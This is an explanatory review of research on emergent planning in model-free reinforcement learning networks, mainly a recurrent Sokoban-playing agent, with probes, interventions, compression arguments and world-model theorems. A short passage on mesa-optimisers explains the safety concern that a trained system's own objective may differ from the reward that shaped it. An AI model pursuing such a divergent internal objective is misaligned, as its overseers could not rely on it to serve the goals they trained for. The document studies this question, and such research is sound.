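# Learned planning inside model-free reinforcement learning networks

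## What it means for a network to plan without a built-in planner

Model-free reinforcement learning uses reward to train a neural network to choose actions, without giving it a model of its environment or a planning procedure. Some of these networks still appear to work out future moves before they act, which researchers call learned or emergent planning. Most of the detailed evidence comes from a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which turns a position into move probabilities in one forward pass.

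Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by stepping onto its square. If a wall or another box is in the way of the pushed box, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In the standard levels, the playable area is eight squares by eight, and the agent has about 120 steps to push four boxes onto four targets.

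### A push that earns a reward and loses the level

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built 200 levels around one such trap. A target lies at the mouth of a corridor, with a box right beside it. Another box and target are at the far end. The agent starts close to the first box and can push it onto the target at the mouth. This earns an immediate reward but blocks the only way into the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box out of the way and enter the corridor over the empty target.

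The network that Bush and colleagues studied solves none of these 200 levels if it has to move immediately, but it solves the vast majority if it can run for a few steps before its first move.

A network might avoid the trap by representing its own later walk through the corridor mouth and using that to choose the current push. Or it might apply a heuristic, a rule such as "keep a corridor mouth free while a box inside is off its target", which uses features of the current board and represents no future move. Both computations produce the same first push, and a network with enough good heuristics could play well for a long time without planning.

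### Reward, value and the missing model

In the version of the game that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again and gains 10 for finishing the level. (Bush and colleagues print the step cost as 0.01.) A policy is a function from what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each action. The return from time *t* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

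G_t = Σ_{t′ ≥ t} γ^(t′ − t) R_{t′}

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1. The value of a situation is the expected return from following the policy from that point. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, the bonus of 10 for finishing a level thirty steps from now is worth about 4 now, compared with 1 for the tempting push. The reward scheme therefore favours patience at the corridor, but it provides no method for working out which push leads to the bonus on a board that is new to the network.

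The training algorithm supplies no such method either. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, describe the usual arrangement, which goes by the name of actor-critic training. One output of the network, the actor, gives the policy π, and another, the critic, gives an estimate *v* of the value. After a stretch of play the algorithm shifts the policy's weights in the direction

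(g_t − v(h_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | h_t)

where h_t is the history of observations, a_t the action and g_t an estimate of the return from the play that followed. If play went better than the critic had estimated, the action becomes more probable; if worse, less. Nothing in the formula refers to boxes, to the rules of the game or to moves the agent might make later.

Model-based methods run a planning algorithm on a transition model, which represents how an action changes the state of the environment. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. It learns its model from experience and then applies Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and picks the move with the best long-run prospects. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, ran its search on the known rules of the game. In both systems, the planning is done by an identifiable piece of handwritten code.

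MuZero picks a move by decision-time planning, which means choosing the immediate action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. Some systems also use a model during training to improve their policy. This is background planning, which Bush and colleagues set aside. They ask whether a model-free network can learn to plan at decision time.

### What counts as planning

Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to classify a deep network that had learned to emulate such a planner almost perfectly. They decided to measure planning by behaviour rather than rule such a network out. An agent that plans should cope with a vast range of new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better when it gets more time to compute. Anyone can run these tests without examining the network's internals, but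 the corridor problem remains, because a rich enough set of heuristics might also pass.

In the same year, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) took the opposite position on a closely related notion. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. On this view, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and good play alone cannot establish it.

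The later Sokoban studies also examine the network's internals, but they define "planning" differently. Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They require that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They drop the usual requirement of an explicit world model, so the network may predict consequences by any means.

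Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish representing a plan from search. They define a plan as the sequence of the agent's future actions, and a network *causally represents* a plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model *m*, such as a logistic regression, can predict the action a_k that the agent will take in a future state s_k from s_k and the network's present state z_t, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average. Second, changing z_t changes the agent's actions accordingly. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

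The two schemes differ on what counts as evaluation. Suppose a network plans a route for a box, the route runs into an obstacle, and the network changes it. Bush and colleagues count this as evidence of evaluation, and hence of planning. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definitions, it shows a plan that improves over time, and it counts as search only if the network has rival plans and chooses between them using some estimate of their value. The two groups studied very similar networks. Bush and colleagues reported an algorithm resembling bidirectional search, which extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues reported a plan but, with low confidence, no search, because they could find no representation of each plan's value. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, but whether the network holds competing plans and scores them is an empirical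 question, and the definitions at least make clear what to look for.

### The network and the instruments

The Sokoban network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), introduced by Guez and colleagues. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next and uses learned gates to control what enters and leaves it. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. In the Sokoban networks, each layer stores 32 numbers at every square of the grid, one for each channel. The layer updates each square from its immediate neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere.

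DRC(D,N) stacks D such layers and runs the whole stack N times per environment step, with each run called a tick. Most of the research is on DRC(3,3), which runs nine layers in sequence before each action. The top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick. Every square also receives a pooled summary of the whole grid, which lets information cross the board quickly. A small conventional network then turns the final grid into action probabilities and a value estimate.

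The network has no search tree or simulator, but its memory persists, so it can build on what it computed at the previous step. Researchers use this to add thinking steps, in which they feed in the same observation again without carrying out the agent's action, so the memory changes but the board does not. The memory also has the same layout as the board, so researchers can examine what the network stores about a particular square. Guez and colleagues chose the design because it has no special bias towards planning. That description is fair when the design is compared with networks structured like search trees, though *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a post summarising the work of Bush and colleagues, concedes that a grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban especially well.

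Researchers read the memory with probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. One of Bush and colleagues' probes predicts, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. They recorded the agent's games, labelled each square afterwards with what had happened, and fitted a weight vector w_k for each of the five outcomes. If *g* is the vector of 32 activations at a square, the probe predicts the *k* for which w_k · g is largest. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve Sokoban on its own. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and the probes on the network's activations did far better.

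An intervention uses the probe to change the network's activations rather than read them. The researcher adds w_k to the activations at a square, so that g′ = g + w_k, and checks whether the agent's play changes to match what w_k represents. The researcher also adds random vectors of similar size for comparison. A large addition pushes the activations outside their normal range, which can make play go wrong for reasons unrelated to plans.

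Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. For example, one could run the network on a corridor level and on a copy without the far box, then transplant the activations at the corridor mouth from the second run into the first. If an agent that had avoided the trap now fell into it, those activations would have carried the information that kept it out of the trap. Patching requires no trained probe and uses values the network itself produced, but its results depend on the choice of the second input.

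### Why a readable future may be an unused one

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of language models, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue against inferring planning from a successful probe. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could likely predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning. The same problem arises in Sokoban. If an agent is halfway down a long corridor and its only rule is to keep walking, its next several moves are perfectly predictable, and a probe can learn to predict them from whatever information about the walls the activations contain.

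Sometimes a probe computes information itself rather than reading it from the network. In an experiment on the board game Othello, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves, then used probes to recover the full board from its activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed the board themselves. Editing the model's internal board gave stronger evidence that the model represented it, because the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

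A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, or that is only correlated with the information it does use. In a 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe for the agent's own future direction reached an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions). Yet editing the network along the probe's vector changed the agent's action as intended in only 7 per cent of cases, or 21 per cent on the most favourable count. These low rates don't show that the network ignores the agent's path. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) edited individual channels for agent movement in the same network and succeeded 53 per cent of the time. They argue that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. A failed intervention is thus much weaker evidence than a successful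 one, because the researcher may have edited the wrong part of the network.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which probing can detect, from "causally active planning sites", which require activation patching to establish. Its results suggest that strong planning-compatible representations do not generally imply causally active planning sites.

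Planning requires more than the causal use of a representation. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires that an internal representation of a future word both cause the model to produce that word later and influence the words leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent *Austin* when it processes *Texas*, and removing that representation may stop it from producing *Austin*, but it would have produced *is* anyway. Likewise, a Sokoban network could store a future move and make it later without the stored move affecting the present one. Look-ahead here means using represented future moves to choose the present move.

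Bush and colleagues tested this directly in an experiment on the corridor levels. They edited only the corridor mouth, adding a representation of the agent stepping in there later, and left the representation of the nearby box unchanged. When they made this edit in the network's second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved levels that it otherwise fails.

### A ladder of claims

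The possible claims about a network can now be set in rough order of strength, each with the evidence it needs.

| Claim | What happens inside the network | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | A rule maps features of the present state to an action and represents no future moves | None beyond competent play; this is the explanation to beat |
| Decodable future move | Activations carry information about a later move | A simple probe on the activations clearly outperforms the same probe on the raw input |
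| Causally used look-ahead | Represented future moves help to choose the present one, along at least one line of play | Changing the represented future move changes the present move in the predicted way |
| Search | The network generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates them and selects among them | Signs of rival plans and of something that scores them, and a change of choice when researchers alter the scores |
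| Reusable planner | The same machinery constructs plans for different situations, goals or tasks | The same components at work across those cases, and coherent plans on unfamiliar problems |

A single network may use heuristics for easy positions and look-ahead for hard ones. Behaviour is still useful evidence even when we can inspect the network's internals. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* argues that if the agent were looking up memorised responses, its internal plan would have no reason to become more accurate with extra thinking time, and that memorised rules may no longer apply on boards unlike those in training. This is a sensible test, but it does not rule out every alternative to planning. A network that used the extra time to work out which squares the agent can reach would also benefit from it, without needing to represent any moves.

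The idea of a mesa-optimiser belongs on the fourth rung. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser, as distinct from the training algorithm that produced it. Such a system needs both search and its own objective. The concept matters for AI safety because that objective may differ from the reward that shaped the system. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, citing its planning process and activations that behave somewhat like a value function. Several of them had earlier looked for search in this network and not found it, so the claim depends a good deal on whether those activations evaluate competing plans.

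The strongest criterion, that the network has a reusable planner, is less clear-cut. A planner is the machinery that constructs plans, as distinct from any one plan. It could be reusable without searching, if it built one plan per board and repaired it as it went. Reuse also comes in degrees. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 900,000 levels and it solves 97.3 per cent of unseen ones, so what it has learned must carry over to new boards. Transfer to a new goal or a different game would be a much larger achievement. Reuse across boards may still help explain why training might produce a planner, since one procedure that works on every board may take fewer bits to specify than all the heuristics it replaces.

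## Why training might produce an internal planner, and why it might not

The idea that planning takes fewer resources than storing an action for every situation predates deep learning. In the 1980s, several AI researchers proposed giving robots "universal plans", tables that prescribe an action for each situation the robot's sensors can detect. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that these tables would be far too big. A robot with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations, and Ginsberg showed by counting that a circuit for a typical table would need on the order of 2^n logic gates, or about a million for twenty sensors. He concluded that a robot has to do some of its reasoning when it acts.

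Ginsberg also noticed that a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so if most tables need a million gates, a small planner can't reproduce most of them either. Planning only helps where the right actions follow some pattern, and other methods can exploit a pattern too. One of his examples is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! (362,880) possible situations. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for it by adding sensors that report how much of the word is already in place and which block to move first to uncover another. A planner therefore has to beat both a plain table and rules built on well-chosen features.

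### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about trained networks. It rests on four premises:

1. The task contains so many different situations or goals that good performance takes a complicated policy.
2. Training favours simpler policies, partly because a network of limited size cannot store a complicated one rule by rule.
3. The situations have enough in common that one procedure can find good actions in all of them.
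4. That procedure has a shorter description than the rules it replaces.

If all four premises hold, training should tend to produce the procedure. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last premise with a maze. A list of every turn through a long maze takes many bits, while a general program for solving mazes is fairly short. If training selected strongly enough for short programs, it might produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. The third premise fails for a network that learns to classify random noise, because no procedure is shorter than the list of answers.

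They also offer a second argument, about whether training or the trained network does the work of finding good actions. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment consists of N situations that each require a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can itself do x bits of optimisation in whatever situation it meets. Training spreads the remaining bits over the N situations, so each situation receives

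(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can apply P = 10,000 bits of optimisation in total, and that it takes f(x) = x² of them to produce a network that contributes x bits of its own in each situation. The remaining bits are divided equally among the situations. With ten situations, the best choice is x = 5, so the network contributes only 5 of the 1,002.5 bits that each situation receives. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, out of a total of 125. With 1,000 situations, it is best to use all 10,000 bits on the network's own ability to optimise, which gives x = 100. More variety therefore favours networks that work out their actions as they go.

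Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that each situation needs a completely distinct policy. This excludes heuristics that work in many situations, which are the main alternative to a planner.

### Counting the bits

For example, an agent might have to reach a goal square, specified in its input, on an eight-by-eight grid with some walls. If it has four possible actions, a table listing which action to take in each of the 64 squares needs two bits per square, or 128 bits per goal.

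A planner could use a flood fill instead. It writes 0 on the goal square, 1 on the open squares next to it, 2 on the open squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the agent. The agent then steps to a neighbouring square with a lower number. Suppose this program takes 1,000 bits. A map of the walls adds 64 bits, one per square, for a total of 1,064 bits regardless of the number of goals. Since 1,064 / 128 is about 8.3, the planner is shorter from the ninth goal on.

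The result depends on the assumption that the program takes 1,000 bits. If it took 10,000, the planner would be shorter than the table only with at least 79 goals, and the board has only 64 squares. Adding boards favors the planner. If the agent has one goal on each board, each new board adds 128 bits to the table but only 64 to the planner, so with a 1,000-bit program the planner is shorter from the sixteenth board on. In Sokoban the agent sees the walls, so the planner does not have to store them and is shorter from the eighth board on.

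The post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even with a maximally efficient code for its entries, a lookup table keeps growing as entries are added, so a program that computes the same function eventually becomes shorter. But many possible programs mix lookup and computation. In the post's comments, a reader asks about one that first computes a simple feature of the input and then looks up the answer.

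Suppose a single wall divides the board into two rooms, with one door between them. An agent can then reach every goal by following one rule. If the goal is in the same room, the agent moves vertically to the goal's row, then horizontally to the goal. If the goal is in the other room, it moves to the door in the same way and steps through. Suppose this rule takes 200 bits, including the positions of the wall and the door. It represents no future moves, and it is shorter than the planner for any number of goals and shorter than the table once there are two or more.

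Extra walls would make the rule fail on some squares. The agent can store each exception in eight bits, six to identify the square and two for the correct action. The totals, in bits, are then:

| Goals | Table | Planner with wall map | Door rule, ten exceptions per goal | Door rule, one exception per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1,064 | 280 | 208 |
| 4 | 512 | 1,064 | 520 | 232 |
| 9 | 1,152 | 1,064 | 920 | 272 |
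| 64 | 8,192 | 1,064 | 5,320 | 712 |

The planner becomes the shortest option at the eleventh goal if each goal adds ten exceptions, but never does if each goal adds only one. Which option is shortest therefore depends on how many exceptions the best heuristics need, not only on the number of situations, and this is hard to work out in advance for a real game. Sokoban levels vary a great deal, which should favour a planner, but they also share corners, corridors and doorways, which should favour heuristics.

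### What gradient descent rewards

Even if a planner is the shortest policy, training might not find it, because the actor-critic update has no term for program length. The post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the case for learned search is much weaker when programs have a fixed amount of computation and training does not strongly favour short descriptions, as in modern deep learning.

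A network also has a fixed number of weights, and there is no penalty for using more of them. If it has room for 8,192 bits, it can store the table for all 64 goals, and the planner's shorter description doesn't increase reward. Limited capacity favors the planner only when the table doesn't fit.

However, some weaker pressures do favour simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on the weights, architectures that reuse the same weights in many places, and the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty. The second matters for the Sokoban network because its layers apply the same weights at every square, which makes it awkward to store a separate rule for each square. But a flood fill is one local rule applied everywhere, so it might take far fewer bits to specify in this network than in ordinary code.

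Hubinger and colleagues contrast deep learning with evolution, which specifies a brain only indirectly, through DNA. That bottleneck favors compact designs. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each weight directly.

Training must also be able to build the planner through small changes to the weights, most of which improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues worry that an optimisation algorithm may not help until a large part of it is in place, but this depends on the algorithm. A tree search that generates continuations but cannot yet evaluate them may well be useless. A flood fill that extends only two squares already helps when the goal is close, and extending it to three helps a little more often, so gradient descent could plausibly build it gradually.

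### Short programs can take a long time

The flood fill is a short algorithm because it repeats one step many times. On a winding board, the goal might be 30 steps away, and the numbers have to spread one square at a time. DRC(3,3) applies nine layers per action, so a simple flood fill over 30 squares would take it four environment steps. The network's pooled summary of the grid travels faster but does not contain the layout of the walls.

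Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short descriptions to favour learned optimisers and pressure for fast computation to work against them, since a lookup table can answer immediately, without searching. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. Memory weakens the pressure for speed, because a recurrent network can store intermediate results and continue at the next step. This is one reason to expect more planning from a DRC than from a network of the same depth that starts afresh with every observation.

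A network can also store the results of planning instead of planning as it runs. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues think this generally favours working out good behaviour during training and leaving the network with a set of finely tuned heuristics. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case, since simple rules are enough for perfect play. Ginsberg criticised universal plans, but he accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, though not for every possible one.

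A planner helps most in unusual situations, which is a problem for the compression argument because an agent rarely meets any particular unusual situation in training, so each one contributes little to the updates. Sokoban partly avoids this problem because it has so many levels that almost every board is new. On such a task, unfamiliar situations make up most of the training, and the agent earns reward for handling them well.

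### A shared world model is not a shared planner

In the grid example, the planner consists of 64 bits that describe the board and 1,000 bits that use the description to choose a route. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction in general terms between a world model, which predicts how the environment changes, and a planner, which chooses actions that serve an objective. Several planners can use one world model, and a video model can predict what comes next without choosing any actions.

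Variety might therefore lead a network to use one world model for many tasks without developing a planner. The door rule does this on a small scale, using the door's stored position for every goal. Theoretical work often treats world models and planners together. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* discusses the conjecture that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has both "an internal world-model and search process".

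For the world model, there is now a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals in a finite environment. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this square, then take this action", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ is small if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. For n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

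|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.17 when n is 20 and about 0.05 when n is 200. Agents that succeed more often or handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts, and the agent will make ten attempts. Its first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, at about 62 per cent. A competent agent therefore switches bets when r rises from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens roughly 70 per cent of the time without examining the agent's internals.

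The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state and acts deterministically, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban violates the last condition, because the agent cannot pull a box out of a corner. The Sokoban network also pursues one fixed objective rather than a goal given as input. So the theorem doesn't apply directly to this network, although it makes it less surprising that the network has a transition model.

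The theorem also doesn't show that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A complete table of good actions for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would, since the observer could place the same bets with it. Sufficiently short-sighted agents also don't need information about the environment. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that if every goal concerns only the next state, the observer may learn nothing about the transition probabilities, even from an optimal agent's choices.

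Later work makes the gap between the two clearer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state, if δ is below one half. In the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually return to the door for another attempt. It only needs to judge which bet is better. Cifuentes notes that the result fails when the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true state, and that it might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

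In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether one failure rate can describe an agent. They prove that if a deterministic agent chooses actions using only the current state and goal, and is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. At P = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n = 20, their bound on the error is about 0.04. Their procedure needs the true probability to certify the agent's estimate, so it can check an agent's world model only against a known environment. The result suggests that a network may model some transitions accurately and others badly. For example, a Sokoban network could model pushes near targets well but positions it never enters poorly.

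These results give no reason to expect the 1,000-bit part of the example. The post *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* says that a proof that a policy can perform robustly well without any agent-like structure would refute the link between behaviour and structure.

### What depth permits

A network that plans in a single forward pass has to fit the whole computation into its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) works out how far ahead a transformer can look with a given number of layers. A transformer is a network whose attention layers let each position in the input draw information from any other. In the paper's task, the input lists the arrows of a directed graph, a start node and a target, and the transformer outputs its path one node at a time.

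The basic procedure is depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise goes back a step. To run this search on a graph of N nodes with many arrows, a one-layer transformer needs a "representation size" (the number of attention heads times width times numerical precision) that grows at least as N². A two-layer transformer can run it with a size proportional to N log N. The first layer copies each arrow's starting node to the position of its end node. In the second layer, one attention head gives a score to unvisited neighbours and another gives a lower score to going back.

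Further layers add look-ahead. For k layers, with k at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer whose horizon is

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

Before each move, this transformer checks whether any unvisited neighbour lies within L − 1 steps of the target. If so, it moves to the first such neighbour; otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. The horizon L is 2 with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

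The horizon grows this fast because each added layer doubles the distance covered. Suppose the network has computed, for each node, the set of nodes within four steps. The next layer can then find every node within eight steps of a given node by merging the sets of all the nodes in that node's set. A flood fill gains only one step per layer. The doubling depends on attention, which can connect distant positions directly, so it does not apply to a DRC, whose updates are local.

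This construction shows that a modest number of layers is enough for a long horizon, but it does not compute a full plan, because its sets record which nodes are reachable and not the moves that lead there. The test gives only a yes or no, so the chosen neighbour may not lie on the shortest path. The transformer also does much of its search by writing out each step and reading it back, which a chess policy network cannot do when it must choose a move in one pass.

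Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent can learn depth-first search, but only for the two-layer transformer without the added look-ahead. They fix the first layer and most of the second, and train only the matrices that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. All the training examples come from one small graph with its node labels shuffled, and each includes the correct search trace with its backward steps. Under these conditions, the learned procedure generalises to every graph with the same number of nodes. In their simulation of the training dynamics, the transformer eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs of 16 nodes. A model-free agent gets only rewards and has to discover any such procedure without examples, so the proof doesn't show whether reward alone would be enough.

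### Predictions

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that an ordinary network trained to estimate the value of moves would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. A strong chess network that chose its moves in one pass without any look-ahead would count against their guess. Look-ahead along a single line of moves would support it only partly, because a tree search compares several lines.

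The compression argument also implies that training on more varied levels makes a planner more likely to develop. Researchers could test this by training identical networks for equally long, some on a few dozen levels and others on hundreds of thousands. The first group could memorize solutions, so the second should be more likely to develop a planner. If both groups developed the same planning machinery, something other than variety, perhaps the architecture, would be responsible.

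The prediction about network size is less clear, because two of the pressures that Hubinger and colleagues describe act in opposite directions. A small network must compress its policy more, while a large one can represent more algorithms and may give gradient descent more ways to reach a planner. If compression matters more, smaller networks should rely more on planning than larger ones that solve as many levels.

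Interventions could distinguish between a planner, stored routes and a world model. If a researcher edits the network's representation of the board to add a wall across the agent's route, a planner that uses this representation should produce a detour, while a stored route should stay the same. Disabling part of a shared planner should disrupt plans for many boards and goals, whereas disabling one heuristic should cause failures only in the situations it covers.

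Finally, a planner that extends its plan step by step should need more time for longer solutions. Extra thinking steps should help most on levels where a move's decisive consequence comes much later, and the part of the plan that researchers can read from the network should grow with each tick.

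## What the Sokoban agent's behaviour shows

Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups tried to train model-free networks to plan by building the outline of a planning algorithm into the network. A value iteration network imitates an algorithm that passes values outward from a goal. ATreeC arranges its computation as a small search tree, and I2A runs a learned model of the environment forward. Guez and colleagues suspected that a network could learn to plan without any of this structure. They gave the DRC a large capacity and a memory, and relied on training to produce a procedure. They then ran their three behavioural tests of planning on the trained agent.

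### New levels and small training sets

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of the standard Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues had kept out of training, which was more than any of the other networks solved.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
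| CNN (plainer convolutional network, no memory) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory, but not arranged as a grid) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

I2A's designers had reported 90 per cent, but they had trained its environment model in advance, which Guez and colleagues did not do. Explicit search remained stronger on the hardest levels. A tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94 per cent of them in 10 hours, while a nine-layer DRC without search solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

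These success rates are weak evidence of planning. The two convolutional networks without memory come close to the DRC, while the LSTM, which has memory but doesn't process the board as a grid, falls well behind. Most of the score therefore seems to depend on grid processing, with the same weights applied at every square. This would help a network that follows local rules as much as one that plans.

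Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. They then tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 per cent of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 per cent, compared with the 34 per cent loss that I2A's designers had reported.

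Memorised solutions can't explain these results, but local rules might. Ten thousand levels contain 40,000 boxes, and the same arrangements of walls recur around them. A rule that handles one box at a time should also work with seven, as long as the boxes don't block each other. Local rules don't explain the difference between the two DRCs as easily, because DRC(3,3) has only about 300,000 more parameters but does about three times as much computation. The extra computation seems to help the network work out what to do on an unfamiliar board, although deeper networks can also detect more complex features.

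If limited capacity forced networks to find general procedures, as the compression argument holds, the smaller network should have generalised better. It generalised worse, but the networks differ in depth as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more varied sets. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set provides a natural curriculum, with easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. Variety may therefore help a planner develop simply by making the game learnable.

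### What six thinking steps change

Guez and colleagues gave the agent up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the DRC's success rate by about 5 per cent but did not improve the LSTM's.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave repeated the experiment in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using a DRC(3,3) that they trained for two billion steps and released. The network has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues had reported about 2 million, but they told Garriga-Alonso and colleagues that some of their published counts were typos.

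Both groups used Boxoban, a collection of levels that Guez and colleagues generated by computer and sorted into three sets. The "unfiltered" set contains levels that were not selected for difficulty. The medium set contains only levels that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory wiped at every step. The hard set contains levels that a well-trained DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts. Because a network that starts afresh at each step tends to fail on the medium levels, they are a favourable place to look for a benefit from accumulated computation.

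Without thinking steps, the replicated DRC network solves 99.3 per cent of unfiltered levels, 76.6 per cent of medium ones and 42.8 per cent of hard ones. A ResNet with more than twice as many parameters solves 97.9, 59.4 and 26.2 per cent. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also compared versions of the two networks that did equally well on unfiltered levels, and found that those versions did about equally well on harder levels too. Memory therefore made the DRC better overall without giving it a special advantage on difficult levels, so its lead on hard levels does not show that it plans across steps.

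On the medium levels, the agent's success rate rose from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent with six thinking steps, and more steps brought no further gain. This increase of 4.7 percentage points means the agent solved about 6 per cent more levels, or a fifth of those it had been failing. Taufeeque and colleagues, who later analysed the same network's weights, write that the rate improves by 4.7 per cent when the network receives the first observation ten times, but Guez and colleagues measured that gain at six steps. Ten was the maximum in their experiment, which may be where the figure of ten came from.

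The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. Without thinking steps, the agent failed many of them because it acted too hastily. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, and timed when each box reached a target. Without thinking steps, the first box arrived about four steps sooner, and the second and third also arrived earlier. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps first pushes a box one square to the right, then goes back for another. By then, a third box can no longer reach its target. With thinking steps, the agent pushes the boxes in a different order and solves the level.

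Acting quickly may be a sensible response to the reward. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so an agent that acts at once can get more reward on average even if it occasionally makes a level unsolvable. But across all medium levels, the agent got every box to its target sooner when it was given thinking steps, because it wasted fewer moves.

These results fit a planner that needs several steps to complete its plan, but the success rates and box timings could be the same if the network were instead improving its description of the board. For example, it might be marking the squares from which a box can never reach a target. The agent might push a box onto one of these squares before the network had marked it, and more time would not help once all of them were marked.

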